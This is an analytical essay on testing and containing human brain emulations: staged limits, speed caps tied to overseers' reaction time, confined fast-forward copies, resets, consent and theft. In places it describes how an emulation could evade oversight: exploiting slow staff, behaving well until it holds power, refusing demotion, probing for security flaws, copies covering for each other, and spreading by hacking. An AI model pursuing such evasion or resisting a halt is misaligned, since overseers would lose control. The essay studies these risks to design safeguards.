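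But lying about a card on request may not use the brain in the same way as protecting a plan made years ago. To check the method on serious lies, the operators would need examples in which they already knew the emulation was lying about its deepest intentions, which are the cases they built the method to find. They could approximate these cases by giving the emulation a secret that mattered to it and a real reason to keep it. If the method detected those lies on new runs and rarely flagged honest answers as lies, that would be meaningful evidence, but I would not rely on it alone. A finding that the emulation was lying would be more useful than a finding that it was not, because the operators could test a suspected lie with further experiments.

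### When the subject is sincere but mistaken

Ruth would pass any lie detector, because she believes that she respects other people's decisions. If an examiner asked whether she would ever drug someone against his will, she would be shocked and say no. Her answer would be false, but the operators would find no hidden plan. Many people are probably wrong about themselves in this way, like the leaders in the Swiss experiments who acted against their own stated view of how to behave.

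Staged situations work better on such people than on liars, who are trying to hide something. The operators could also measure an emulation's self-knowledge. They could describe the shop to Ruth's emulation, ask how often it would drug the soup in 100 mornings like that, then reset it and run the mornings. If it predicted none and did it eight times, the operators would have little reason to trust what it said it would do with a country's medical supplies. If it predicted eight, it would be no safer in the shop, but the operators could trust its warnings about itself more.

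The operators might also show the emulation the recordings. A thoughtful person who saw herself drug a customer eight times might be appalled and ask for rules that would prevent it. Another might explain why each case was an exception. Either reaction would reveal more about her than her first answer did. But if the emulation changed its mind after watching the recordings, it would no longer be in the state the operators tested. The earlier results would no longer fully apply, and the tests would have to begin again.

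The test might also give false reassurance about how the emulation would use power, because a shop gives it so little. An emulation that respected customers' wishes every morning for a year might overrule people's wishes once it was responsible for millions of lives and could see how many would die. Testing this properly would mean letting it believe for a long time that it held such responsibility, and the effects might take subjective decades to appear.

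An emulation may know itself perfectly and still have mistaken moral beliefs. Suppose it sincerely thinks adults have no right to refuse treatment, says so openly and acts accordingly. The recordings contain no lie and no gap between its words and actions, so whether the examiners fail it depends on their view of when people may refuse treatment. If they all agree with the emulation, they will record a pass. A project can reduce this risk by recruiting examiners who disagree with one another about morality, and by having each write down what would count as a failure before seeing any results.

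## Testing in stages before running at full speed

Since no test can settle what an emulation values, a project would want to discover its mistakes while the emulation was still too weak to do much harm. The project would begin with tight limits on speed, running time, copies and outside contact, then relax them one at a time, each only after the emulation had passed the tests for the previous stage. Relaxing two limits together would be quicker, but if the emulation then turned hostile, nobody would know which change was responsible.

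Only the beginning of such a programme comes from the literature. Sandberg and Bostrom set out milestones that start with worms, continue through larger animals and end with an interactive human emulation. The human stages in the table are a reconstruction that combines the repeated testing and resets that Shulman and Salamon describe with the common argument for running slowly at first.

| Stage | Fault it could expose | Evidence for going on | Result that would stop the programme |
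|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, from worms to large mammals | the method loses memories or temperament | trained habits survive, and keepers recognise the individual | copies keep their skills but not their temperaments |
| Human runs of minutes to days | damage, such as confusion or missing emotions | answers match those the subject gave before the scan | a coherent emulation with altered feelings that nobody can explain |
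| Up to a year at human speed, with ordinary company | distress, instability, loss of warmth | mood settles, and old friends find the same person | cruelty or despair that returns after every restart |
| Several years at human speed | early drift | no more change than in living people of the same age | a steady decline in concern for others |
| Higher speed | isolation, and staff who cannot keep up | the same conduct at each speed, and staff who can still halt it in time | attempts to exploit the staff's slowness |
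| More copies | shared weaknesses, secret cooperation | copies report one another's misconduct | copies cover for one another |
| More outside contact and real responsibility | manipulation, misuse of power | it gives up authority when asked | it hides an action or resists a halt |

The roadmap borrows a rule from the writer Nick Szabo that suits the last column. Anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. A team should likewise write down the results that would make it stop before it has spent years on an emulation it hopes to keep. Some faults can be repaired, but after any repair the emulation should go back to the first human stage, because a change to the software can disrupt something that worked before.

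### Animals before people

Sandberg and Bostrom start with pieces of a nervous system, such as a retina, then move to a worm, a snail or an insect that can learn, a mouse or rat, and a larger mammal. If the snail learned a habit before the scan, testing its copy for that habit could show whether the copy remembers, as with the worm taught where to forage. One group at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop would start even smaller, with the simplest set of neurons it could find, and then move up to more complex systems.

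Researchers can also use small animals to learn which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and using the results to decide what a mammal project has to record.

The roadmap assigns the "investigation of safety concerns" to large mammals but gives no details. A project could, for example, scan two dogs from the same litter, one patient with children and the other inclined to snap. Suppose both copies know their names and fetch a ball, but their owners can't tell which is the patient one. The method would have preserved skills but lost temperament. This is the failure a human project has most reason to fear, and the test would have revealed it in an animal that can do little damage.

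Researchers could also run long tests on emulated animals at high speed. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulated mouse would live through a century in about five weeks, and it still could not outwit anyone. If it became frantic after forty subjective years, the software would probably contain an error that builds up slowly. But if it stayed calm, that would be only weak evidence that an emulated person would stay stable, because a person can also change by thinking.

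How long a project could spend on animals depends on whether computing power or scanning is holding it back. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human and a macaque about 14%. If computing power is the bottleneck, mouse emulation should become affordable 11 to 19 years before human emulation, and macaque emulation three to five years before. If computers are already powerful enough and scanning is the last obstacle, the gap could be much shorter. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates that tests on mice would take months, as would preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain. A hurried project might allow little more than that for the animal stage. A longer animal stage also carries a risk, if Benson-Tilsen is right that AI developers could exploit the partial emulations.

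### From a few minutes to a few years

The brain works on time scales from milliseconds to decades, a range of at least twelve orders of magnitude by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. Current tests cover very little of that range. In one of the most advanced benchmarks, a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in a zebrafish larva's brain from the previous 10 seconds. A model could predict those 30 seconds perfectly and still go wrong an hour later.

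Each human run should therefore be many times longer than the one before. If the first lasts a minute and the length increases tenfold each time, the fourth lasts about 17 hours, the fifth a week, the sixth ten weeks, the seventh nearly two years and the eighth 19 years. Faults in the slower chemistry might appear in the runs that last hours, sleep problems after a day or two, and depression or coldness over several weeks.

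An emulation may be frightened or clumsy at first without being damaged. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may need time and effort to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies. The staff should decide beforehand how long to allow for this, or they could keep dismissing a real fault as slow adjustment.

An early version that could not form new memories might mislead the engineers in the opposite way, by appearing very stable. Once they gave it the ability to learn, its earlier record would provide almost no evidence about drift, and they would have to restart the human stages.

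At human speed, the subject's friends can visit the emulation, argue with it and notice if something is off. Their company also makes the results easier to interpret. Loneliness might explain why an emulation living alone grew cold, so the staff would have more reason to suspect the copying if this happened among friends. The emulation's surroundings matter for the same reason. According to the roadmap, a simple virtual world like a computer game's may be enough for testing, but someone who lived there for long would probably feel confined. A world that convinced all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of what the brain model needs, so simplifying the world would save almost no computing power.

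In the longer runs, the project could give the emulation and a few of the subject's living friends the same questionnaires. Events such as a war or a family death can change people's values, so a shift in the emulation's answers would be less alarming if the friends' answers had shifted similarly.

### Why speed needs its own limit

Suppose the staff need ten minutes to notice a problem, agree on it and halt the program. The time the emulation has to act, as it experiences it, is ten minutes multiplied by its speed relative to a human's. At a hundredth of human speed, it would have six seconds. At human speed it would have ten minutes, and at 1,000 times human speed nearly a week. A project could use the same calculation to set a speed limit. If it never wanted the emulation to have more than an hour to act before the staff could stop it, it would have to limit the emulation to six times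 human speed.

An automatic alarm would allow a higher speed. If it stopped the program within one second, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 17 minutes of subjective time to act. But an alarm detects only the kinds of trouble its programmers foresaw, and the emulation would still have a week to cause any other kind.

Running the emulation slowly would give the staff more time to check it. If a minute of its life took an hour and a half, they could examine its brain activity while it was still composing a sentence. They could get much the same benefit at human speed by pausing the program at every important decision, but the constant pauses would make the emulation useless for most work.

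A thousand copies at human speed can do roughly as much work as one copy at 1,000 times human speed, but the risks differ. With enough staff, somebody could watch each slow copy. After a year, each slow copy would have aged only a year, whereas the fast one would have aged a thousand. But a thousand copies might conspire, and they would share any weakness the tests had missed.

Projects have a financial incentive to run emulations fast. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Running two copies instead doubles the memory as well. One very fast emulation is therefore cheaper to run than many slow ones doing the same amount of work, but its overseers are far less likely to be able to follow what it does.

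### Scarce and ample hardware

The first emulations might run slowly even if nobody chose to slow them down. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and was 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. An earlier simulation of the cerebellum alone, on a Japanese supercomputer, was 578 times slower than real time. Both were feasibility trials with fairly simple neurons.

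Memory and the links between chips now limit large brain models more than raw processing power does, and they have improved much more slowly. Peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while link capacity has grown by a factor of 1.4 in the same time. Suppose a project could just manage human speed today, and it replaced its chips with newer ones but never added more. At those rates, it would reach 1,000 times human speed in about 13 years if processing were the constraint, but in about 41 years if the links were. Better software could shorten either wait, for instance by calculating only when a neuron fires instead of updating every neuron at every step.

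Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. This is a reason to hurry, which is hard to reconcile with spending years on animal work. Hurrying to finish while computers were slow would help a project only if it then spent the slow years on testing. Some people also doubt that anyone would want slow emulations, and expect projects to wait until they can afford to run them at human speed. In that case, a project would have a slow period only if it chose to run its emulations below full speed.

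Salamon considers the possibility that scanning or neuroscience will take longest to develop, leaving hardware plentiful when the first emulation works. Computers may have improved for decades by then, and the emulation could run at 100 or 1,000 times human speed almost at once. She sees this as an advantage because it would give emulated researchers more time to design careful safety measures. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead, about what the United States had over its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb, would give them 4,000 years. But they would have to remain trustworthy for that long, or hand over to trustworthy successors, and nobody would have watched an emulation live for even one century.

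Present hardware falls between the two scenarios. djbinder's memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, and would run at up to about five times real time. By 2024, xAI had assembled 100,000 such chips in one cluster, enough for two to ten emulations. That is too few to take over an economy, but at top speed each emulation would live through a year in about ten weeks.

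### A year of testing and a century of running

Suppose a project has run the emulation of a retired judge at human speed for a year. She has been patient and truthful throughout, her old colleagues recognise her, and she has passed every test. At eight o'clock on a Monday morning, the staff start a fresh copy from the first day's saved state at 1,000 times human speed. By five that afternoon, the copy has lived for more than a year, longer than any emulation they have tested. By the following Monday, it is 19 years older than the judge was when they scanned her.

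The year of testing would have exposed a badly damaged copy, and probably one that was going to break down within months. But it gives the staff no evidence about whether the emulated judge would lose patience after thirty years without a holiday, and at this speed the emulation will reach that point on the eleventh day.

To find out how the judge changes over a century, they could run her for a century at human speed, which no project would do. They could also run her for ten years at ten times human speed, or for 36.5 days at 1,000 times human speed, but they are testing her to find out whether it is safe to run her that fast for that long. Scarce hardware makes the emulation easier to control but harder to test, because at a hundredth of human speed, a year of testing covers less than four days of its life.

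The long tests would also be expensive. At the memo's estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one emulation would cost between $175 million and $700 million a year. A subjective century at five times human speed would take 20 years and cost $3.5 billion to $14 billion. By some estimates, that is comparable to the cost of the whole project, and the test would provide evidence about only one life.

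### Sending a confined copy ahead

One solution is to run a copy fast but give it no power. The judge's copy might live in a simulated town with companions running at the same speed, on machines with no connection to any others. The staff could not follow its life in real time, but they could save its state every subjective month, producing 1,200 saved states over a subjective century, and restart any of them at human speed to talk to it. If the copy seemed callous at the end of the century, they could interview it as it was at fifty years, then at twenty-five or seventy-five depending on the result, and find the month when the change began in about eleven interviews. This search works only if the change was lasting, since the interviews could miss a bad decade from which the copy recovered.

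Confinement is harder to guarantee at this speed, because the copy would have a hundred years of its own time to look for a security flaw while the staff had only five weeks to notice. The staff could reduce the danger by letting no output leave the machine until the run ended, so that the copy could not use their replies to plan its next move. The interviews would still carry some risk, but the staff could stop them because they would run at human speed.

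Even a perfectly secure run would only test how the judge responds to a century of confinement. Nobody in the simulated town would really depend on her, and she would never spend thirty years arguing with a government department. She might go mad because the town was so small, or she might stay kind there while a working copy grew bitter in its job. Several runs with different companions and work would help, but each would cost about as much as the first.

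A more modest arrangement is to keep the confined copy somewhat ahead of the working ones. Suppose the working copies run at human speed and the confined one runs ten times as fast. After ten years, the workers have aged ten years and the confined copy has completed its century. If the confined copy goes wrong at 40, which it reaches after four years, the project has 36 years to decide what to do before the workers reach the same age. The drawback is that the workers have to stay slow. If they ran at five times human speed, they would reach 40 after eight years, and the project would have only four years' warning.

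### Resetting copies before they outlive the tests

Shulman's short-lived copies would avoid the need for the long test, because the project would replace each one with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its values could drift. If the project had tested the judge for two subjective years, it could run working copies at 1,000 times human speed and replace each one after 17 hours, so that none ran longer than the tests had covered. Roughly 500 copies would work in succession over a year of outside time.

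The project would have to count each copy's age from the original saved state. Shulman suggests that when a job requires preparation, an employer could save a new snapshot once the copy has learned what it needs, and start later workers from there. This saves a lot of teaching, but a worker started from a snapshot taken in the eighteenth month has only six months left of the period covered by testing.

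The main practical drawback is that each reset loses what the copy had learned. Each new copy would begin by reading its predecessors' notes. Suppose it took a week to absorb the notes from one career. After about a hundred careers, or ten weeks of outside time, a new copy would need nearly all of its two years to catch up. Summaries would help, though they would leave out much of what makes an experienced person good at a job. The notes could also carry a change of attitude past the reset. If one copy came to distrust the staff in its last month and wrote down why, the next would read those reasons on its first morning, written in its own style by the person it trusted most.

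Resetting the emulation also leaves in place any changes that earlier copies made to the world. The five-hundredth copy would wake with the judge's original temperament, but it might inherit control of courts or data centres that earlier copies had gradually acquired. If the tests had never given a newly started copy that much authority, her good record over two years would be a poor guide to how this copy would behave on its first day.

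These methods would be just as useful to a tyrant. Salamon compares them to the Panopticon, a design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. An owner could test and retest one person from the same starting point, then put copies into narrow roles in which their behaviour was predictable. Salamon points out that "Big Brother" could use resets to keep a person's goals as he wanted them. Shulman imagines a police force with one copy for every other resident. Dictators have usually had to worry that a conscript would refuse to fire or that an official would grow ashamed of his work, but copies could be reset before they had served long enough for that to happen.

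Much therefore depends on who decides which saved state to restart. Shulman describes joint inspection teams for governments that distrust each other. Each government would contribute copies it trusted, every member would be able to raise the alarm independently, and messages to the outside would be short and public. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they had learned against the country they had inspected. An emulation project could similarly require several independent bodies to approve each restart, so that its owner could not quietly replace the judge with a more obedient version of her. Salamon also thinks that moral objections might rule out using emulated people this way at all.

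### How much several stages add

Imagine 1,000 projects, each about to start human testing, and suppose that 100 of their emulations are dangerous. The risk for any one project is then 10%. Every project uses three stages. Each stage catches half of the dangerous emulations that reach it and never rejects a safe one. If the stages err independently, 50 dangerous emulations pass the first stage, 25 the second and 12.5 on average the third, alongside all 900 safe ones:

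remaining risk = 12.5 ÷ (900 + 12.5) ≈ 1.4%

But all three stages might miss the same cases. The first would then catch 50 dangerous emulations, the other two would catch none, and the remaining risk would be 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3%. The last two stages would have taken years and only made the staff more confident.

Real errors would probably be a mixture. Suppose that 60 of the 100 dangerous emulations have faults that show: damage from a poor copy, an unstable mind, or values that begin to drift within a few years. For these, the stages plausibly err independently. Damage that goes unnoticed in an hour's conversation may be obvious after a week, and an emulation that seems well after a week may be in despair months later. Three stages that each miss half of these emulations would reduce the 60 to 7.5.

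Suppose some of the other 40 intend to behave well only until they have real power, and the rest are sincere but would change once they had it. The early stages don't give them that power, so all 40 would pass, and the remaining risk would be 47.5 ÷ 947.5, or 5%. With ten stages instead of three, it would still be 4.3%. The split between 60 and 40 is invented, but any such group creates a minimum risk that more stages of the same kind cannot reduce.

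A project could get below that floor only with stages that involve real power. It might put the judge's emulation in charge of a hospital's supplies for a year, then take the job away and see how she reacts. If she bullied the nurses or falsified a report to keep her post, the project would learn something that no conversation would have revealed. But an emulation would also pass this test if it was waiting for a chance at greater power, or if its character could survive running a hospital but not a country.

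The project could move the emulation on to a city's hospitals, and then a region's, as long as the staff were sure they could take each job back. Eventually, the next promotion would give the emulation enough power to refuse a demotion. Its conduct in the smaller jobs would be some evidence of how it would use that power, but if that evidence misled the staff, they could no longer reset the emulation. The staff could instead withhold that promotion and keep the emulation in jobs, and at speeds, where people could still stop it.

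## Obstacles to the precautions: the emulation's interests, rivalry and theft

Keeping the judge's emulation slow, confined and limited to small jobs works only as long as the project is willing and able to continue. She may have a moral claim to better treatment. A rival that tests less may overtake the project, and a thief could run a copy of her without any limits.

### What the tests would do to the emulation

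If a human emulation can suffer, testing it is an experiment on a person. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he calls a suffering human emulation "as bad as a human suffering" and thinks people who doubt whether emulations feel anything should assume they do.

Sandberg also expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers would have a duty to look after them. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version. The answer matters because, by the estimate given earlier, one emulation would cost $175 million to $700 million a year to run, so a project that had to keep every damaged one running could not afford many failures. Storing one to three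 petabytes would cost only $240,000 to $720,000 a year at about $20 a terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage. A stored emulation experiences nothing, and somebody might repair it later, so storage is much easier to defend than deletion.

Deleting an emulation may not be the same as killing a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that emulations could have a different moral status from living people, because quantum physics may prevent anyone from copying or fully predicting a living brain. He thinks this could support a workable moral code even if nobody ever finds out whether emulations are conscious. On such a view, deleting one of a hundred identical copies would destroy nothing unique. But a copy that has lived for a year since its last save is no longer identical to the others. Backups also don't reduce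 the pain an emulation might feel during a test.

The philosophers Bradley and Saad make the most detailed case against testing in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Once she can think coherently, the company makes her believe that she has escaped, then gives her chances to copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. The testing lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years in the outside world, before OpenMind allows her a limited release.

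Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this wrongs her. Seven of them correspond closely to precautions that a careful project would want to take:

| Precaution | Wrong |
|---|---|
| staged escapes and temptations | deception |
| deleting copies after a test | destruction |
| machines with no outside connection | confinement |
| recording the activity of every neuron | surveillance |
| limits on abilities | stunting |
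| tests under grief, betrayal or loneliness | infliction of suffering |
| altering values after a failed test | brainwashing |

The other three are creating her for the company's purposes, exploiting her labour and giving her no say in the rules she lives under.

Emma is a harder case than a faithful copy would be. She starts as an average of many people and has no coherent mind for millions of subjective years, and much of her worst treatment comes from the effort to give her one. The judge's emulation would wake up with the judge's mind and values. If it failed a test, the project could store it and choose another subject instead of brainwashing it to change its values. The project would still need deception, confinement and surveillance to find out whether the copy is safe.

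Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can't justify its treatment of Emma by saying that her life is good on the whole. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. They add that a pleasant life for a later copy does not make up for what happened to an earlier one. They also reject self-defence as a justification, because most of the deleted versions posed no immediate threat and OpenMind created the danger itself. They compare the deletions to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody might misuse their skills.

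That comparison is fair for deletion but less fair for confinement. Most people accept the quarantine of someone who has done nothing wrong but may carry a dangerous disease, because it lasts only weeks, the patient gets good care, and a court can review the decision. A project could offer an emulation similar care and review, but it could not promise that the confinement would end, because the tests might never be conclusive.

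Doubt about whether emulations are conscious does not remove the problem. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require a justification, since airlines and drinks companies may not impose risks anywhere near that high. The problem is more pressing because so much testing is needed. The three million one-hour trials that would give good assurance about a day of fast running add up to about 342 subjective years, and the 1.1 billion trials needed for a year of running add up to about 125,000. If there were a 1% chance that the emulation could suffer, and the trials were unpleasant, the expected harm of the larger set would be equivalent to putting living people through 1,250 years of such trials.

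Bradley and Saad want developers to delay building such systems until somebody has worked out how to test them ethically. They do not claim that ethical testing is impossible.

### Consent given before the scan

A subject could agree to the tests in advance, but *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about choosing the first subject, points out that the contract would be between the researchers and the original human, not the emulation. If the emulation stopped seeing the value of the work, the researchers would have to decide whether they could terminate the emulation.

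If the emulation is a new person, the subject had no more right to agree to the precautions on its behalf than a woman has to sign a contract for her twin. If it is the same person, the subject's agreement carries more weight. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests that in this case people could also contract with somebody before the scan to protect their emulated lives. Even so, people can usually withdraw their agreement. A volunteer can leave a drug trial, and courts do not force employees to keep working until their contracts end.

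If the subject agrees to the precautions before the scan, that agreement helps predict whether the emulation will accept them, but it is weaker grounds for imposing them. A faithful copy would remember agreeing and would still have the reasons that persuaded the subject. But it would also know things the subject didn't, such as what confinement feels like.

Resets make this kind of agreement too easy to obtain. If the judge's emulation accepts the tests on its first morning but refuses to go on after eight months, the staff could restart the state they saved on the first morning and get its agreement again, as often as they liked. For consent to mean anything, the staff have to honor the refusal at least for the copy that made it, and they should store that copy rather than continue testing it. They should also treat the refusal as evidence about what later copies will want after the same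 experience.

People can consent to some deception. Participants in psychology experiments sometimes agree to be misled, provided they learn the truth afterwards. The judge could agree to staged escapes on the same terms, but her emulation would remember the agreement and suspect a test whenever something surprising happened. Bradley and Saad think that aligning Emma requires so much deception that she could never give informed consent, and that consent counts for little when a company has engineered it by altering someone's mind. They also point out that nobody could ask Emma for consent before the process that gave her a mind. This last point does not apply to the judge, who could be asked, and could consult her lawyer, before the scan.

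Others think that a third party can consent. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* argues that an ethics committee can consent on behalf of a mind that does not exist yet, much as parents implicitly do for a child. The person consenting must have the patient's best interests in mind and must not be mainly concerned with the success of the experiment. That condition is hard for safety tests to meet, because their main purpose is to protect everybody else. A committee could reasonably approve a test of whether the emulation is in pain, but it would have more trouble showing that a test was in her interests if it made her believe someone close to her had died.

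A contract also affects who applies. Someone who readily signs away the right to refuse confinement and deletion may be heroic, or may care little about what happens to copies, which is one of the attitudes a project has most reason to avoid.

### How ill-treatment could make a decent emulation hostile

Harsh testing could defeat its own purpose by giving a decent emulation good reasons to oppose the people who run it. Nobody has evidence from emulations, but the crew of the Moscow isolation experiment had five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. Harsh testers might also deceive an emulation about its situation or threaten to delete it, and the crew faced nothing comparable from mission control.

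Erasing the emulation's memory of a cruel test would not reliably prevent this. The judge's emulation knows that the staff can reset it, and it could work out from the date, or from how well they predict its answers, that it has been through the test before. If the staff later put it in charge of the project's records, it could also read what happened to 500 earlier copies.

The emulation's anger would not necessarily mean that its values had changed. An emulated judge who had spent her career deciding when the state may lock people up would probably object to what she found, and more strongly on behalf of the other copies than on her own. In the story of Emma, she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, and OpenMind deletes the belief. If a project treated every such objection as a fault, it would keep only the emulations that did not mind cruelty.

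A project could reduce the danger by making promises and keeping them. It could describe the kinds of test to the subject before the scan, store copies instead of deleting them, reveal each deception when the test was over, and pay for an independent advocate with the power to halt a test. Each promise would make the tests somewhat less informative. An emulation that expects to learn the truth later will think harder about whether it is being fooled now, and an advocate might stop a test that would have exposed a fault. But an emulation that had found the staff honest would have something to lose by turning on them, which would help even if its values were imperfect.

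### How much time a lead buys

Testing delays a project, and considerate testing delays it more than harsh testing. Salamon's argument about lead time suggests that a leading project could take the extra time, since an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 4,000 years during a four-year lead.

The calculation leaves out the time before anyone can trust the emulation at that speed. Including it gives:

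subjective lead = (outside lead − outside time spent testing) × speed-up

A project with a four-year lead that spends three years testing gets 1,000 subjective years before its rival's emulation is working. If it tests for all four years, it gets none. A rival that skips testing can run its emulation at full speed from the first day and gain subjective time just as quickly. A lead is therefore most valuable to a project that skips testing, even though that project is the least trustworthy with the extra time it needs more than any other.

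The speed-up may also be far smaller. Present hardware seems to allow at most about five times human speed. At that speed, an emulation could do 20 years of work in four years, or five years of work if testing took up three of the four. Twenty years is enough for a serious research programme, but it leaves little room for mistakes.

Salamon mentions another advantage of speed. Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as technology improves. If emulations sped up as fast as computers did, computers would not seem to them to get any faster, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. This would help the leading project work safely, but it would not slow down anyone outside it.

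Project leaders who fear a rival may decide that skipping the tests is the responsible choice, because the rival would be worse. Simple arithmetic shows how much worse the rival would have to be. In the earlier example of three independent stages, testing lowered the risk of a dangerous emulation from 10% to 1.4%. Suppose that testing gives the rival a 30% chance of overtaking, that skipping the tests removes this chance, and that only the winner's emulation matters. If x is the risk from the rival's emulation, then:

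risk with testing = 0.7 × 1.4% + 0.3 × x

risk without testing = 10%

Testing is safer for the world unless x is more than about 30%, which would make the rival's emulation at least three times as dangerous as the project's own untested one. Some rivals may be that dangerous, but each project can believe this about the other, and neither can easily check.

Bradley and Saad add that this excuse is self-fulfilling. If every company mistreats its emulations to stay ahead of companies that would treat them worse, together they create the race that each uses as its excuse. Bradley and Saad think the front-runner has a special duty not to start a race. In practice, a front-runner would probably slow down only if it could see what the others were doing.

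### One owner or several

The earlier argument for strict regulation or a single owner of the technology was about self-modification, but it applies equally to testing. A monopoly could spend ten years on the human stages without losing anything to a competitor, and could turn away reckless volunteers whom a second project would have accepted. The argument appeals more to people who fear accidents than to people who fear bad actors, because nobody would be left to stop a single owner with bad intentions.

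Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide at first, which would help regulators. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one in a year with the gel method would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Inspectors could look for orders on that scale, much as they look for uranium enrichment equipment. Regulators could then require every project to pass the same tests, which would remove the reward for skipping them without giving one organisation all the emulations.

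Whoever controlled the only emulations would decide which person to copy, how many copies to run and which saved state to restart. Only that owner would have access to Shulman's police force of identical, regularly reset officers. The government that enforced the monopoly would have similar power, even if a company formally owned the hardware.

Chomanski objects to monopoly for the emulations' own sake. He calls someone extremely vulnerable when they lack something they need to flourish, only one other party can supply it, and that party is free to refuse. An emulation needs somebody to keep its computer running. Sandberg, whom he quotes, adds that anybody with access to that computer could erase, change or secretly copy the emulation. Chomanski compares creating an emulation to letting a human embryo grow into a child with an indestructible implant that lets one man alter the child's personality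 or kill the child by pressing a button. The implant would be harmless if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but since they can't, the child's safety depends on what stops the man from using it.

The usual proposal is to have an official oversee the scientist. Chomanski doubts that this would be enough, since officials are no more virtuous than scientists. He cites studies which found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He would prefer emulations to earn money and spend it on protection, choosing between competing agencies or even countries, because an agency that neglected its clients would lose them.

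The freedom to change protectors would suit an established population of emulations better than the first one, which would have no income and no agencies to choose from. It also conflicts with staged testing, because an emulation could leave before its tests are finished, and a dangerous one would have the strongest motive to find a country with low standards. This freedom would be much safer if every place the emulation could go applied the same limits, but leaving would then do little to free it from them.

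A compromise is a single programme that no one body controls. One organisation could own the hardware, another could hold the keys needed to restart a saved state, and a third could employ the emulation's advocate. None of them could run a copy alone. This would be slow, and the three might still collude, but it would protect outsiders from the owner and give the emulation more than one party to appeal to.

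### Stolen copies

All these arrangements assume that the project keeps control of its files. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. In their view, emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processor time, but more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if that time is easy to steal.

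An emulation that has to buy processor time can multiply only as fast as its income allows, and the sellers can see how much it buys. If it can break into other people's machines, it can multiply as fast as it finds weaknesses, and every new copy can help look for more. In the extreme case, which Salamon fears, one person's copies could take over by hacking. Computer security may therefore matter as much as the emulation's values, because secure machines would limit the harm that even a malicious emulation could do.

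Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer emulation to come early, while processors are slow. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan many brains before neuroscientists fully understand the brain. Once someone worked out how to run the scans, many different people could be emulated at about the same time, so no one person would have a long head start.

Their advice on openness also depends on security. Publishing the methods would make emulation safer if projects can secure their computers, but openness may be more dangerous if serious insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open research because in 2014 they saw some reason to think that computers could be made secure. Recent forecasts about AI are more pessimistic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that if developers soon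 train an AI that can replace the best human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the finished model. Like an AI model, a scan is a large file that is very expensive to produce but easy to copy, so the same attackers would want it and might well get it.

The size of the emulation file gives some protection against theft. At 100 gigabits a second, copying one to three petabytes would take between 22 hours and nearly three days. If the project limited outgoing traffic to one gigabit a second, copying would take three to nine months, and the staff would have a good chance of noticing. But an employee could carry the same data out on a few dozen large disks. The thief would also need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced chips to run the emulation at human speed. For now, that rules out ordinary criminals but not governments or the largest companies.

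Someone who steals the scan can ignore all of the project's tests and limits. The thief can start from the state saved on the first day and run any number of copies at any speed. If the project chose its subject well, those copies will start out with decent values and may refuse to help. But the thief can reset them after each refusal and try another lie, threat or argument until one works. The project's own records would make this easier, because after thousands of staged situations they would show which kinds of pressure made the judge's emulation give way. More thorough testing would therefore make the records more useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her.

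Sandberg, in the passage Chomanski quotes, recommends that emulations own or have legal protection over the hardware they run on, and suggests encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Encryption could make a stolen file useless, but it might keep the project's staff from observing the emulation's brain. If they kept a key for inspections, a thief would try to steal the key. A tamper-resistant machine might be better if it ran the emulation only at approved speeds and erased its contents when anyone opened it. But the erasure would destroy that copy and, if there were no backup, the last trace of the person.

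### If advanced AI comes first

The first emulation's values matter most if it is one of the most capable minds in existence, which would require it to arrive before advanced AI. Even then, Bostrom's second transition, to AI, would probably follow. If r is the risk from that transition and the first, to emulation, carries a risk of 8%, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − r)

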